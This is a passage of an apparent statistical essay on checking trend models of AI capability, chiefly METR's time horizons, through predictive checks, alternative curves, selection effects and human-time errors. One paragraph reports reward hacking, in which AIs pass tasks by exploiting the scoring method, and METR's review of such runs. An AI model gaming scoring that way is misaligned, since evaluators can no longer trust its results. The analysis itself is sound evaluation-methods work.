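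A check that compares success rates within bands of human time is harder to interpret because the fit has already adjusted to the failures on short tasks, which shifts part of the misfit to other bands. The real data may look acceptable below a minute and then show more successes than the replicates at around an hour. An analyst who saw only the excess at an hour might look for its cause in the hour-long tasks. Refitting the curve without the shortest tasks shows whether they are the cause.

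Until early March 2026, METR's software made the curves even shallower because it mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes. Correcting this reduced the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%. The weighted average of log human time over an AI's successes is useless for checking the model, but it could have exposed this mistake. With the penalty, the average is higher for the successes predicted by the curve than for the real ones. Any difference beyond rounding error means that the software is not maximising the intended likelihood.

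#### Alternative curves

Barry also fitted a range of other models:

| Model | How it differs from METR's |
|---|---|
| Fixed slope | All AIs have the same slope |
| Reliability ceiling | Success rates can't exceed 99.5% |
| Beta-binomial with ceiling | Runs of the same AI on the same task share a success rate that varies around the curve |
| Cauchy curve | The curve approaches 0 and 100% much more slowly |
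| Weibull curve | The curve comes from survival analysis, with failure in the role of death |
| Least squares | Probabilities near 0 or 100% have less influence |
| Local regression, splines and moving averages | The curve has no fixed formula |

The reasonable alternatives give 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differ by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. Compared with METR's curve, they lower recent AIs' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

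Barry then left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the others. The fixed slope did best on both squared error and log-likelihood, but METR's own curve, the reliability ceiling, the Weibull curve and one form of local regression all came fairly close. The held-out error therefore gives some reason to prefer the fixed slope, but it isn't enough to choose between the curves for an AI at the edge of the task suite, because they disagree most at task lengths with few or no tasks, which contribute little to the error.

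Splines beat the fixed slope in Nguyen and Fithian's comparison but not in Barry's. The likely reason, given by Nguyen and Fithian, is that Barry fitted a separate spline to each AI, and one AI's results are too noisy to determine a detailed shape. A shared spline uses the results of all 26 AIs, so it can reveal a flat stretch that they have in common.

The beta-binomial model is the only one in the table that accounts for agreement between runs, and its correction is probably too small. Barry fixed the variance of the success rate at $0.1\,p(1-p)$, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1 between runs. With eight runs per pair, that raises the probability of agreement by at most 11 percentage points, so it could close only about half of the 23-point gap. The model has no separate difficulty for each task, so this one term has to account for every source of agreement.

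### How much tasks of the same length differ

If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "a time horizon at 80% success" can mean two things, which Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, calls typical and marginal. The typical 80% horizon is the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task picked at random from those of that length.

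A simple case shows why the two differ. An AI with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 has a $1/(1+T/60)$ chance of success on a typical task of $T$ minutes, so its typical 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Suppose half of all tasks are as hard as typical tasks ten times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks a tenth as long. On 15-minute tasks, the AI then succeeds 29% of the time on the hard half and 98% of the time on the easy half, an average of 63%. Its average success rate reaches 80% only when the tasks take about 4 minutes.

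The loss is so large because an easy task can raise an 80% chance of success by at most 20 points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80. At 50% the two effects balance. On 60-minute tasks, the AI succeeds 9% of the time on the hard half and 91% on the easy half, which averages to 50%, so both definitions give the same horizon.

Moss fitted a Bayesian item response model in which a task's difficulty depends on the time it takes humans plus a random amount. The random amounts were large enough that a sizable share of tasks were as hard for AIs as typical tasks 22 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic AI from early 2025, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long because METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as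 equally hard.

Thomas Kwa, who developed the time horizon method with colleagues at METR, replied that METR's figures are closer to the marginal definition. METR fits the curve to all runs on tasks of a given length, hard or easy. In the example above, the AI would complete 63% of its runs on 15-minute tasks, so a curve fitted to those runs would pass near 63% rather than 80%. The spread in difficulty makes the fitted slope shallower even though the model has no term for that spread. Barry agreed. Moss accepted that METR's figures were not typical horizons, but doubted that a method could produce marginal ones without explicitly averaging over the difficulties.

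Kwa and Barry seem right about what the fit approximates, although a logistic curve can't follow the true average exactly. But the estimates still disagree. For the newest AI in Moss's analysis, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while Moss's marginal estimate was about 5 minutes. Barry had built another Bayesian model, also with the marginal definition, and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the strongest AIs. The two Bayesian models used the same definition and much the same data, but their estimates differed by more than a factor of ten.

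Barry guessed that the difference comes from tasks whose human times are expert estimates. Moss's model has a single spread for all tasks, so errors in the estimates count as differences in difficulty and shorten the marginal horizon. Barry treated the tasks with estimated times separately and calculated horizons only for tasks that people had completed. Nguyen and Fithian's model instead lets the spread change with task length. Their success curves average over the spread, as Moss recommends.

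A predictive check could narrow this down considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate on tasks that take 1 to 15 minutes should be below 80% if its 80% horizon is 0.8 minutes, and above 80% if METR is right. The analyst would hold the AI and the human times fixed, redraw families, tasks and runs from Moss's model, and compare the simulated success rate in this range with the real one. Redrawing only the runs would be a much weaker test, because the simulated data would reuse the difficulties estimated for the real tasks.

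### Effects on horizons, trends and error bars

These misfits differ greatly in how much they change the published numbers. For Opus 4.6, one can convert each change in the 50% horizon into the time that AIs would need to make it up, assuming that horizons double every 4.3 months:

| Change | New 50% horizon | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|
| Failures below 15 minutes become successes | 9 hours | 1.8 |
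| Lowest of the reasonable alternative curves | about 8 hours | 2.7 |
| Public tasks left out | 7.2 hours | 3.2 |

METR's 95% interval for this horizon is far wider than any of these changes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours, equivalent to nearly 16 months of progress. Only 19 of the tasks had an estimated human time above 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. Barry likewise regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve. METR's more recent capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes an appendix on time horizon diagnostics.

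The misfit can matter even though the alternatives lie inside the interval. Most of the changes that Barry tried lower the 50% horizons of recent AIs, which suggests a bias in one direction. METR's bootstrap refits the same curve every time, so adding more tasks of the same lengths would narrow the interval around a biased value.

A bias that affects only the newest AIs also changes the slope of the trend slightly. In a series like the invented one of 14 AIs, lowering the last horizon by 35% would lengthen the fitted doubling time from 4.3 months to 4.5, and lowering the last three by 35% would lengthen it to 4.8. Errors in human time also have little effect on trends. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

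The largest gap is in the agreement between runs, but it probably has the smallest effect on METR's headline figures. Ignoring the correlation gives too much weight to pairs with many runs, but most pairs have the same number. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, a success curve can be right even when the runs around it are not independent. However, error bars that treat every run as new information will be too narrow. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of an AI's average success rate should be about 2.1 times what eight independent runs per task would give, even before allowing for similarities within families. METR avoids this mistake because its bootstrap resamples families and tasks as well as runs. An interval calculated by simulating independent runs from METR's curve would be too narrow.

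The spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length matters most for horizons at 80% and above. If it shortened all 80% horizons by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same, but the forecast dates would change. In Moss's model with steady growth, the typical 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 and the marginal one in October 2030. That 20-month gap comes entirely from this spread, which is also the part of the model on which Moss and Barry disagree most.

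## Accounting for how the scores came to be reported

The simulations so far have not modeled how the AIs and tasks in the data were selected. Somebody chose which AIs to test, on which tasks and with what software, and which results to put on the chart. A replicate is a fair comparison only if the simulator applies the same steps. If it skips one, the real data may look different from the replicates even though the model of AI progress is right. Other measurement errors are harder to notice because the model is fitted to data that contain them, so its replicates reproduce them.

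### Charts of record-setters

A chart of the frontier can't fall, because every AI on it set a record when it came out. But replicates simulated from the steady line in the 14-AI example have about 3.5 falls on average, and only about 3 in 1,000 have none. If the real series consisted of 14 record-setters, counting falls would show a clear misfit because other AIs were left out, even if the growth curve was exactly right.

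In a shorter series the check can miss the selection. Nine of the 14 simulated AIs set a record (the sixth is just below the fourth). A line fitted to these nine has a scatter of 0.35 doublings rather than the simulation's 0.5, because the selection removed most of the low values. Plug-in replicates at the same nine dates have 1.1 falls on average, and about a quarter have none, so the series of records, which has none, looks ordinary. The analyst would wrongly conclude that AIs stay close to the trend. The nine also lie 0.29 doublings above the true line on average, so a typical release has a horizon about 18% shorter than the chart suggests.

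To account for this selection, the analyst can simulate every release, pick out the record-setters in each replicate, and compare only those with the real ones. This requires knowing how many AIs were released without setting a record. If that number is unknown, the analyst can approximate by keeping the dates of the real record-setters and discarding every replicate in which the score ever falls. The fit must also account for the selection. Otherwise it will underestimate the scatter, and the replicates will vary too little.

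METR's data lie somewhere between a complete series and a frontier chart. When METR introduced its current task suite, version 1.1, in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 AIs that had them on the old one. METR left out the rest because they were no longer available, needed major changes to the software that lets an AI use tools, or had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend. As a result, 11 of the 14 had been state of the art when they came out, compared with 17 of the 33.

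A simulator can copy the last rule by dropping any AI that is too far below the current record. METR doesn't say how far is too far, so the analyst has to guess the cut-off, and it makes sense to try several. Missing results are less of a problem when the reason they are missing is unrelated to the AI's ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent AIs without a horizon and warns against treating the results as a complete record of the most capable AIs. If these AIs are missing only because METR lacked the time to test them, the analyst can use the real release dates of the tested AIs in every replicate and ignore the rest.

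### Scores near a limit

FrontierMath is a hard mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. The best score on its top tier, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version that month. A straight line through these two scores rises by 6.6 percentage points a month and passes 100% eleven days after the second score.

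Replicates from that line would contain impossible scores, so this misfit is easy to catch. Modeling the log-odds of success fixes this, but broken questions can still keep the best AIs below 100%. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) gives an extreme example: if broken tasks capped every AI's success rate at 98% and the model ignored this, every AI's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

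Scores also lose information near the limit, and no choice of noise can restore it. On the log-odds scale, the rise from 5% to 97.6% is 6.65 units in 14 months. Suppose the best AI has an expected score of 97.6% on a benchmark of 50 problems, or 48.8 correct answers. Six more months at the same pace would raise the expected number to 49.9. Replicates with this growth would be hard to tell apart from replicates with no growth, so a check on this benchmark could pass a model of steady growth long after growth had ended.

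#### METR's longest tasks

Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but METR's longest tasks take 30 hours. An AI with a true horizon of 60 hours and a success curve with a slope of 0.86 would complete a 30-hour task 64% of the time and an eight-hour task 85% of the time. Its success rate would stay above 50% at every task length in the suite, so any estimate of its horizon would be an extrapolation.

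Claude Opus 4.6 is already close to this position. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 critique of METR's tests, gives the model's success rate as 94% on tasks that take people between about 16 minutes and an hour. The model succeeds 98% of the time on the 82 tasks below four minutes, so those tasks add almost no information about its horizon. A METR researcher replied that the horizon was "beyond the ability of METR to accurately measure" with this suite. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

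The uncertainty can also be lopsided. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is about 2.5 doublings above the estimate, and the lower end is 1.2 below it. For the first GPT-4, both ends are about one doubling away. A trend model that gives every AI the same normal scatter produces replicates whose last points vary too little, especially upward, so one very high estimate at the end of the real series can look like an acceleration. Simulating the runs on METR's actual tasks and refitting the success curves gives the last points roughly the right spread.

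Leaving out the unreliable estimates introduces a different error. Suppose the trend line reaches 16 hours and the analyst drops every AI above that. About half of the AIs released then would disappear, and the rest would lie 0.4 doublings below the line on average, which would look like a slowdown. It is better to keep these AIs in the data as "above 16 hours" and apply the same limit to the replicates.

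Weak AIs can disappear in a similar way. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* repeats the analysis using only the fully private tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had never succeeded on any of these tasks, so their horizons were undefined and they dropped out. A replicate should likewise drop any AI that has no successes, because keeping it would mean inventing a horizon, and the early part of the trend would then depend on that invented value.

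### New tasks and new set-ups

A score depends on both the AI and its set-up, meaning the software, tools and instructions that connect it to the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's AIs and 70.3% with the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize. If a chart combined the 100% with older scores from the standard set-up, a model without a term for the set-up would count the extra 29.7 points as ability. No replicate could reveal this error if each AI had only one score, because the effect of the set-up could not be separated from that of the AI itself. To separate them, the analyst needs scores from both set-ups for some of the AIs.

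When METR moved to new software, it gave the old tasks to five AIs both on Vivaria, its own earlier software, and on Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The other two changed by less than 10%. Because the changes differed between AIs, the simulator should draw a separate effect for each AI and set-up rather than apply a single correction to all of them. Across these five AIs, the change has a standard deviation of about 0.4 doublings, but part of that is ordinary variation between runs.

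METR also chooses a set-up for each new AI using a small separate set of tasks, so luck on the main tasks can't influence the choice. The choice may matter less than many people expect. The critique about the bigger boat originally criticized METR for not trying Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to a correction, METR had tested both and found no significant difference.

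#### Two versions of the suite

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 to make the new suite. Horizons on the new suite are 35% and 57% shorter for two versions of GPT-4 and 55% longer for GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon is 4.7 doublings longer than the first GPT-4's on the old suite and 5.9 doublings longer on the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two estimates don't use exactly the same AIs.

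METR published horizons on both the old and new task suites for seven AIs. In a line fitted to the logarithms of these horizons, one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on the new one. This matches the ratio of the two doubling times, 165 days and 131 days. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope drops from 1.26 to 1.03. Those two AIs have horizons of a few minutes, on the flat stretch of the success curve, where small changes in the tasks can move a horizon a lot. This sensitivity may explain much of the apparent increase in speed.

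A change of test suite halfway through a series is hard to detect. Suppose that in the 14-AI example the last seven AIs took a new test that lengthened their horizons by half a doubling. The fitted doubling time would fall from 4.3 months to 3.8. Comparing the slopes of the two halves would not reveal the change, because moving a whole half up leaves its slope the same. A better test quantity is the jump at the date of the switch, estimated with the same slope for both halves. With 14 AIs, its standard error is 0.54 doublings, so the check would detect a jump 80% of the time only if it were about 1.5 doublings, or nearly a factor of three.

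METR's long-run trend combined old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones from GPT-4 onwards. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the line fitted slightly less well. Each replicate for checking this combined series should use the old tasks for those three AIs and the new tasks for the rest.

The number of runs per task also matters. METR's results page describes six runs per task, while its earlier data typically contain eight. At a 50% chance of success, six independent runs all agree 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for eight. A simulator that always generates eight runs would produce too little agreement for the newer AIs. METR also reviews runs for reward hacking, where an AI gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring method, and changes the scores of some of them. If its reviewers have become better at spotting this, the same behavior counts as success for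 an early AI and failure for a late one. The analyst can't detect this from the published successes and failures, but can simulate different detection rates to see how much they would change the trend.

### Tasks that developers may have seen

An AI may have trained on the answers to public tasks. In Barry's analysis for METR, leaving out the 34 public tasks cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 40%. To check whether a drop this large is unusual, an analyst can remove the same tasks from every simulated dataset and refit the curve. This accounts for the loss of data, which by itself makes an estimate less stable when it is near the length of the suite's longest tasks.

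If the drop is larger than in nearly all replicates, the model fits the data poorly, but the cause remains unclear. The research problems caused most of the drop, and all five are public, compared with only 1 of the 66 shortest tasks and 28 of the 157 longer ones. Extra success on the research problems could come from training on public material or from particular skill at optimisation, and the suite has no private research problems that would help distinguish the two. If the simulator included a term for an advantage on public tasks, that term would combine both effects.

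Other evidence favours the innocent explanation. Besides Anthropic's denial and Opus 4.6's strength on other optimisation work, METR's simple checks found no sign that it had memorised the research problems. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also both failed one public task every time, which is slight further evidence because training on the published solutions should have helped there too. Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon. Still, many recent AIs have somewhat shorter 80% horizons without the public tasks, so the comparison is worth repeating for each new AI.

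Training on tasks similar to the benchmark's is harder to detect than training on the benchmark tasks themselves. METR points out in its note on limitations that anything software can grade automatically can also become training material. If a developer trains an AI on many exercises that resemble METR's tasks, its success rates on the public and private tasks rise together. Comparing the two then shows no difference, although the AI may be much less capable on work that doesn't resemble METR's tasks.

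### AIs with a common origin

The trend models so far treat each AI's deviation from the line as an independent draw. But AIs from one developer share data, methods and often much of their training, and some AIs learn from the outputs of others (distillation). Of the 20 AIs with fitted curves in Barry's note, 11 come from OpenAI, 8 from Anthropic and 1 from Google.

Suppose the 14 AIs come from two developers with seven each, and the deviations of any two AIs from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the average level then doubles, from 0.13 doublings to 0.27. The effect on the slope depends on the order of the releases. If the developers take turns, the standard error of the slope falls from 0.018 doublings a month to 0.013, because both developers are present throughout and the differences between them largely cancel out. If one developer made the first seven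 AIs and the other made the last seven, the standard error rises to 0.032, because a difference between the developers then looks like growth.

When developers alternate, the correlation between neighbouring residuals is a poor way to detect similarity between AIs from the same developer, because neighbours always come from different developers. A better check is to multiply the residuals of each pair of AIs from the same developer, average the products, and subtract the average for pairs from different developers. This check is still weak with seven AIs per developer. Results on individual tasks contain far more information. For each pair of AIs, the analyst can correlate the residuals from the success curve across all 228 tasks, then see whether pairs from the same developer are more alike in the real data than in the simulated replicates.

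If scores are correlated among AIs from the same developer, the simulator needs an effect for each developer, both in the trend and on groups of tasks. A new AI might also inherit part of its predecessor's deviation. Distillation between companies is harder to include, because outsiders seldom know who learned from whom. If every AI has learned from much the same material, the shared part of their results looks just like task difficulty. Replicates simulated with the fitted difficulties will reproduce it, so the check will pass.

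Testing AIs on the same tasks makes comparisons between them more precise. According to METR's limitations note, the error bars for comparing two AIs are somewhat smaller than their separate intervals suggest, because their results are correlated. A simulator should therefore draw one set of tasks and use it for every AI. Drawing new tasks for each AI would make the differences between them too noisy.

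### Random errors in human time

METR's horizons depend on how long people take to complete tasks, and the recorded times are rough. Barry estimated that 80% of single attempts by skilled people are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true time, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of about 4. The standard deviations of the natural logarithms are 0.78 for one attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. Taking the geometric mean of four attempts reduces the 0.78 to 0.39.

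Some errors are obvious without a statistical model. For example, the task contributor reports that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours.

The longest recorded times are probably too long, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if its time was overestimated. When an AI completes such a task, it appears to have done longer work than it has. Errors in the recorded times also make success depend less steeply on recorded time, which tends to shorten 80% horizons.

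To estimate the size of these effects, Barry used a method called simulation-extrapolation. It adds further random errors to the recorded times on purpose, with variance $\lambda$ times that of the errors already there, and refits the success curve to 200 data sets at each level of $\lambda$. If $h(\lambda)$ is the resulting horizon, the method fits

$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)}=e^{b\lambda}$$

and extends the curve back to $\lambda=-1$, where the errors would vanish. For Opus 4.6 this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. With one slope shared by all AIs, the reduction was only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, so two curves that had disagreed by more than three hours came out almost equal.

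The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon rose by between 0% and 150% in the middle 95% of simulated data sets. For AIs before Opus 4.5, the errors did not substantially affect 50% horizons. As a simpler test, Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent AIs by 10–15%.

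Random errors in the task times have an effect that a predictive check can look for. With a slope of 0.86, a typical error in an expert estimate moves the log-odds of success by 0.90, enough to turn a 50% chance into 71% or 29%. A typical error in the mean of four attempts moves them by only 0.34. If tasks with estimated times and tasks with measured times vary equally in real difficulty, success rates should therefore scatter more around the curve on the tasks with estimated times. The comparison has to use tasks of similar length, because the estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

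To include these errors, the simulator draws a true time for each task, generates the runs from the true times, and then adds errors to the true times to produce the recorded times used in the fit. The real recorded times already contain errors, so adding errors to them would count the errors twice. This is intended in simulation-extrapolation, but a replicate should include the errors only once.

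### Errors that replicates reproduce

A steady bias in human time leaves no trace at all. If every recorded time is too long by a factor $c$, the fitted horizons are too long by the same factor, and

$$\log(c\,h_j)-\log(c\,T_i)=\log h_j-\log T_i.$$

The success probabilities stay the same, so the replicates do too. No test quantity computed from the runs can detect the bias, however large it is.

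In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people changes horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times barely changed, as one would expect when a bias multiplies all horizons by the same number. Including random uncertainty about the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%.

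Leaving out people's failed attempts is one source of such a bias. METR uses only successful attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28–47%. Simulating this requires a model of when people give up, and the AIs' results contain no information about that.

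A bias that grows with task length can be just as undetectable and still change the doubling time. Suppose the recorded time is $T_i'=c\,T_i^k$. The fit then gives $h_j'=c\,h_j^k$ and a slope of $\beta_j/k$, which again leaves every success probability unchanged. But each doubling of the true horizon appears as $k$ doublings, so the estimated doubling time is too short by a factor of $k$.

METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If the error grew evenly from none on the shortest tasks to a factor of 2 on the longest, $k$ would be 1.075, and a doubling time of 4.3 months would appear as 4.0 months. This supports the argument in METR's limitations note that errors related to task length would have little effect on the long-run trend.

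The same note includes an objection from Tom Cunningham, also of METR, that most long tasks have no measured human time, so an error confined to them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. In the 14-AI example, an error that doubled only the last three horizons would shorten the fitted doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.7. The error might leave a bend in the success curve at long task lengths, but the same bend would appear if long tasks really were easier for AIs than their length suggests, and a flexible curve would fit the bend in both cases.

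ErnestScribbler names another bias that the reanalysis could not test. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and AIs have improved faster than the chart shows. Testing this would require data on who attempted which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

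## Checking the trend over time

An analyst who has properly modeled the tasks, the runs and the selection of AIs still has to choose a growth curve. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves to METR's current data. All four use the same item response model for the tasks and differ only in how ability rises with release date. Under the linear curve, horizons grow exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months. The quadratic curve accelerates, and the saturating curve levels off. The power law can speed up or slow down, but the fit favors acceleration.

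The four fit about equally well but give very different forecasts for the 50% horizon. The longer threshold below, 125 years, comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

| Curve | One month: mean date | 125 years: mean date | 125 years: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
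| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold. Each interval assumes that its curve is right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior, so the data provided almost no information about it.

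### Why the curves look alike so far

All four curves have to pass through the same cloud of points, and the AIs scatter around any of them by more than the curves differ from each other. The 14-AI example shows how large the effect is. Adding a little curvature to its steady line gives

$$\log_2 h = 3 + 0.233\,t + 0.002\,\big[(t-12)^2-55.4\big],$$

where $t$ is in months and the 55.4 keeps the average level unchanged. The doubling time now shortens from 5.4 months at the start to 3.6 at the end, which is a substantial acceleration. Yet the curve is never more than 0.18 doublings from the line during the two years, while a typical AI is 0.5 doublings away from either. Replicates from the two would be hard to tell apart by eye, and a test for curvature at the 5% level would detect the difference only 11% of the time.

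Five years after the data end, the curved trend is about 10 doublings above the straight line, a factor of more than 1,000. It takes only 3.2 years to reach the level that the line reaches in five.

Moss compared the curves by ELPD-LOO, which measures how well a model predicts each observation when fitted without it. The scores differ by at most about 6 points. This comparison may not be very sensitive to the choice of curve. If each observation is one AI's result on one task, the AI's other results still determine its ability quite well, so the growth curve has little effect on the prediction. Leaving out whole AIs, or redrawing their abilities from the curve, would test the curve more directly, but there are probably too few AIs for either test to show which curve is best.

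### The kink in the older data

When Moss added METR's AIs released before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the trajectory had a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly. The four curves' scores were even closer together than before, within about 3 points.

Such scores only rank the curves against each other. If the real series bends more sharply than nearly all the replicates from each of the four curves, a fifth curve is needed. Moss suggested a line with a break around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning AI, but didn't fit it because the programs take a long time to run.

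People noticed the kink when there was very little evidence for it. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated a doubling every 7 months, but noted, based on only six data points, that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every 3 to 5 months. Later AIs confirmed the speedup, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months from 2024 on. A check on the six points would very likely have passed the steady trend, even though it was wrong.

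### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for the same change in four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems in which an AI has only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools

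Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early part of the series, measured the prediction errors on later AIs, then added one more observation and repeated the process until the series ended. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the next six months.

A straight line did clearly worse than accelerating curves on the first three measures. The best model used one line for reasoning AIs and another for the rest. Reasoning AIs started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch doesn't claim a precise growth rate.

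WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch offers two plausible explanations. It suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting, which would mean that acceleration is confined to the kinds of work they train for, mostly programming and mathematics. It also points out that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning AIs, so a break could easily go unnoticed. In that case, acceleration may be general.

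Predicting later data is a sensible way to compare curves for forecasting, but it doesn't give an error rate. Epoch checked the stability of its rankings by dropping single observations or short stretches of data, which it calls an approximate technique rather than a formal test. Seven of the eight curves can accelerate, so one of them might often win narrowly even if growth were steady. To estimate how often, an analyst could simulate many steady series with the same release dates, run the whole comparison on each, and count how often an accelerating curve wins by at least as much as in the real data. Epoch's default series contains only record-setting models, so the analyst would need to filter the simulated series the same way.

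### Repeating the search for a break

One of Epoch's eight curves is a line with one break, at a date estimated from the data. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster from April 2024 than before, and that METR's time horizons rose 40% faster from October 2024.

A computer that finds a break date has tried many dates and kept the best one. Five independent looks at the 5% level raise at least one false alarm with probability

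$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23.$$

Neighbouring break dates use nearly the same data, so trying ten of them produces fewer false alarms than ten independent tests would. In the 14-AI example, suppose the analyst fits two lines that meet at the break, which can fall anywhere from the third AI to the twelfth. If the scatter is known, a threshold of 1.96 standard errors flags about one steady series in six. To bring false alarms back to 5%, the threshold has to rise to about 2.5 standard errors.

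An analyst with a simulator doesn't need to work out this correction, because they can run the same search for the largest change of slope on each replicate. If they also compared several curves or tried several ways of preparing the real data, they have to repeat those steps on each replicate too.

The correction makes a break harder to detect in a series this short. A break in the middle would have an even chance of being detected only if the doubling time dropped from 4.3 months to 2.4 in the second half. If the date of the break were fixed beforehand, a drop to 2.7 months would be enough.

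The estimated date of a break that size also has a standard error of about three months. Two independent estimates of the same break could easily be six months apart, so Epoch's dates of April and October 2024 don't show that the index and the horizons broke at different times. The dates also don't identify the cause very well, since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, between the two.

### A break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

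The most striking recent break is in pretraining loss, a measure that involves no tasks. Pretraining is the stage in which an AI learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the AI gave to each successive token (a word or part of one). Lower loss means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's AIs since GPT-3.5.

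*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected lines to this series, which covers 13 AIs and uses the same held-out data from OpenAI's own code for each. The fit leaves out one of OpenAI's internal AIs. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.066 takes three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one.

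The ratio is sensitive to small errors in the earlier slope because that slope is close to zero. With the later slope fixed at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 would give a ratio of 4, and one of 0.016 would give a ratio of 10. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as about 4 to 10 times, depending on the fit. The difference between the slopes, 0.134 a year here, is a better test quantity for a predictive check because a small error in the earlier slope hardly changes it.

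Searching over dates can make a small bend look large, but it seems unlikely to produce a break like this from a steady decline. The bigger doubts concern the measurements and the shape of the earlier series. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while GPT-4.5, released between them, scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Replicates simulated from a straight line with independent scatter would seldom show a plateau with one such large exception.

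Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some of the progress. That could make the earlier slope too shallow and the ratio too large, but it couldn't create a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small.

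#### Loss and capability can break at different times

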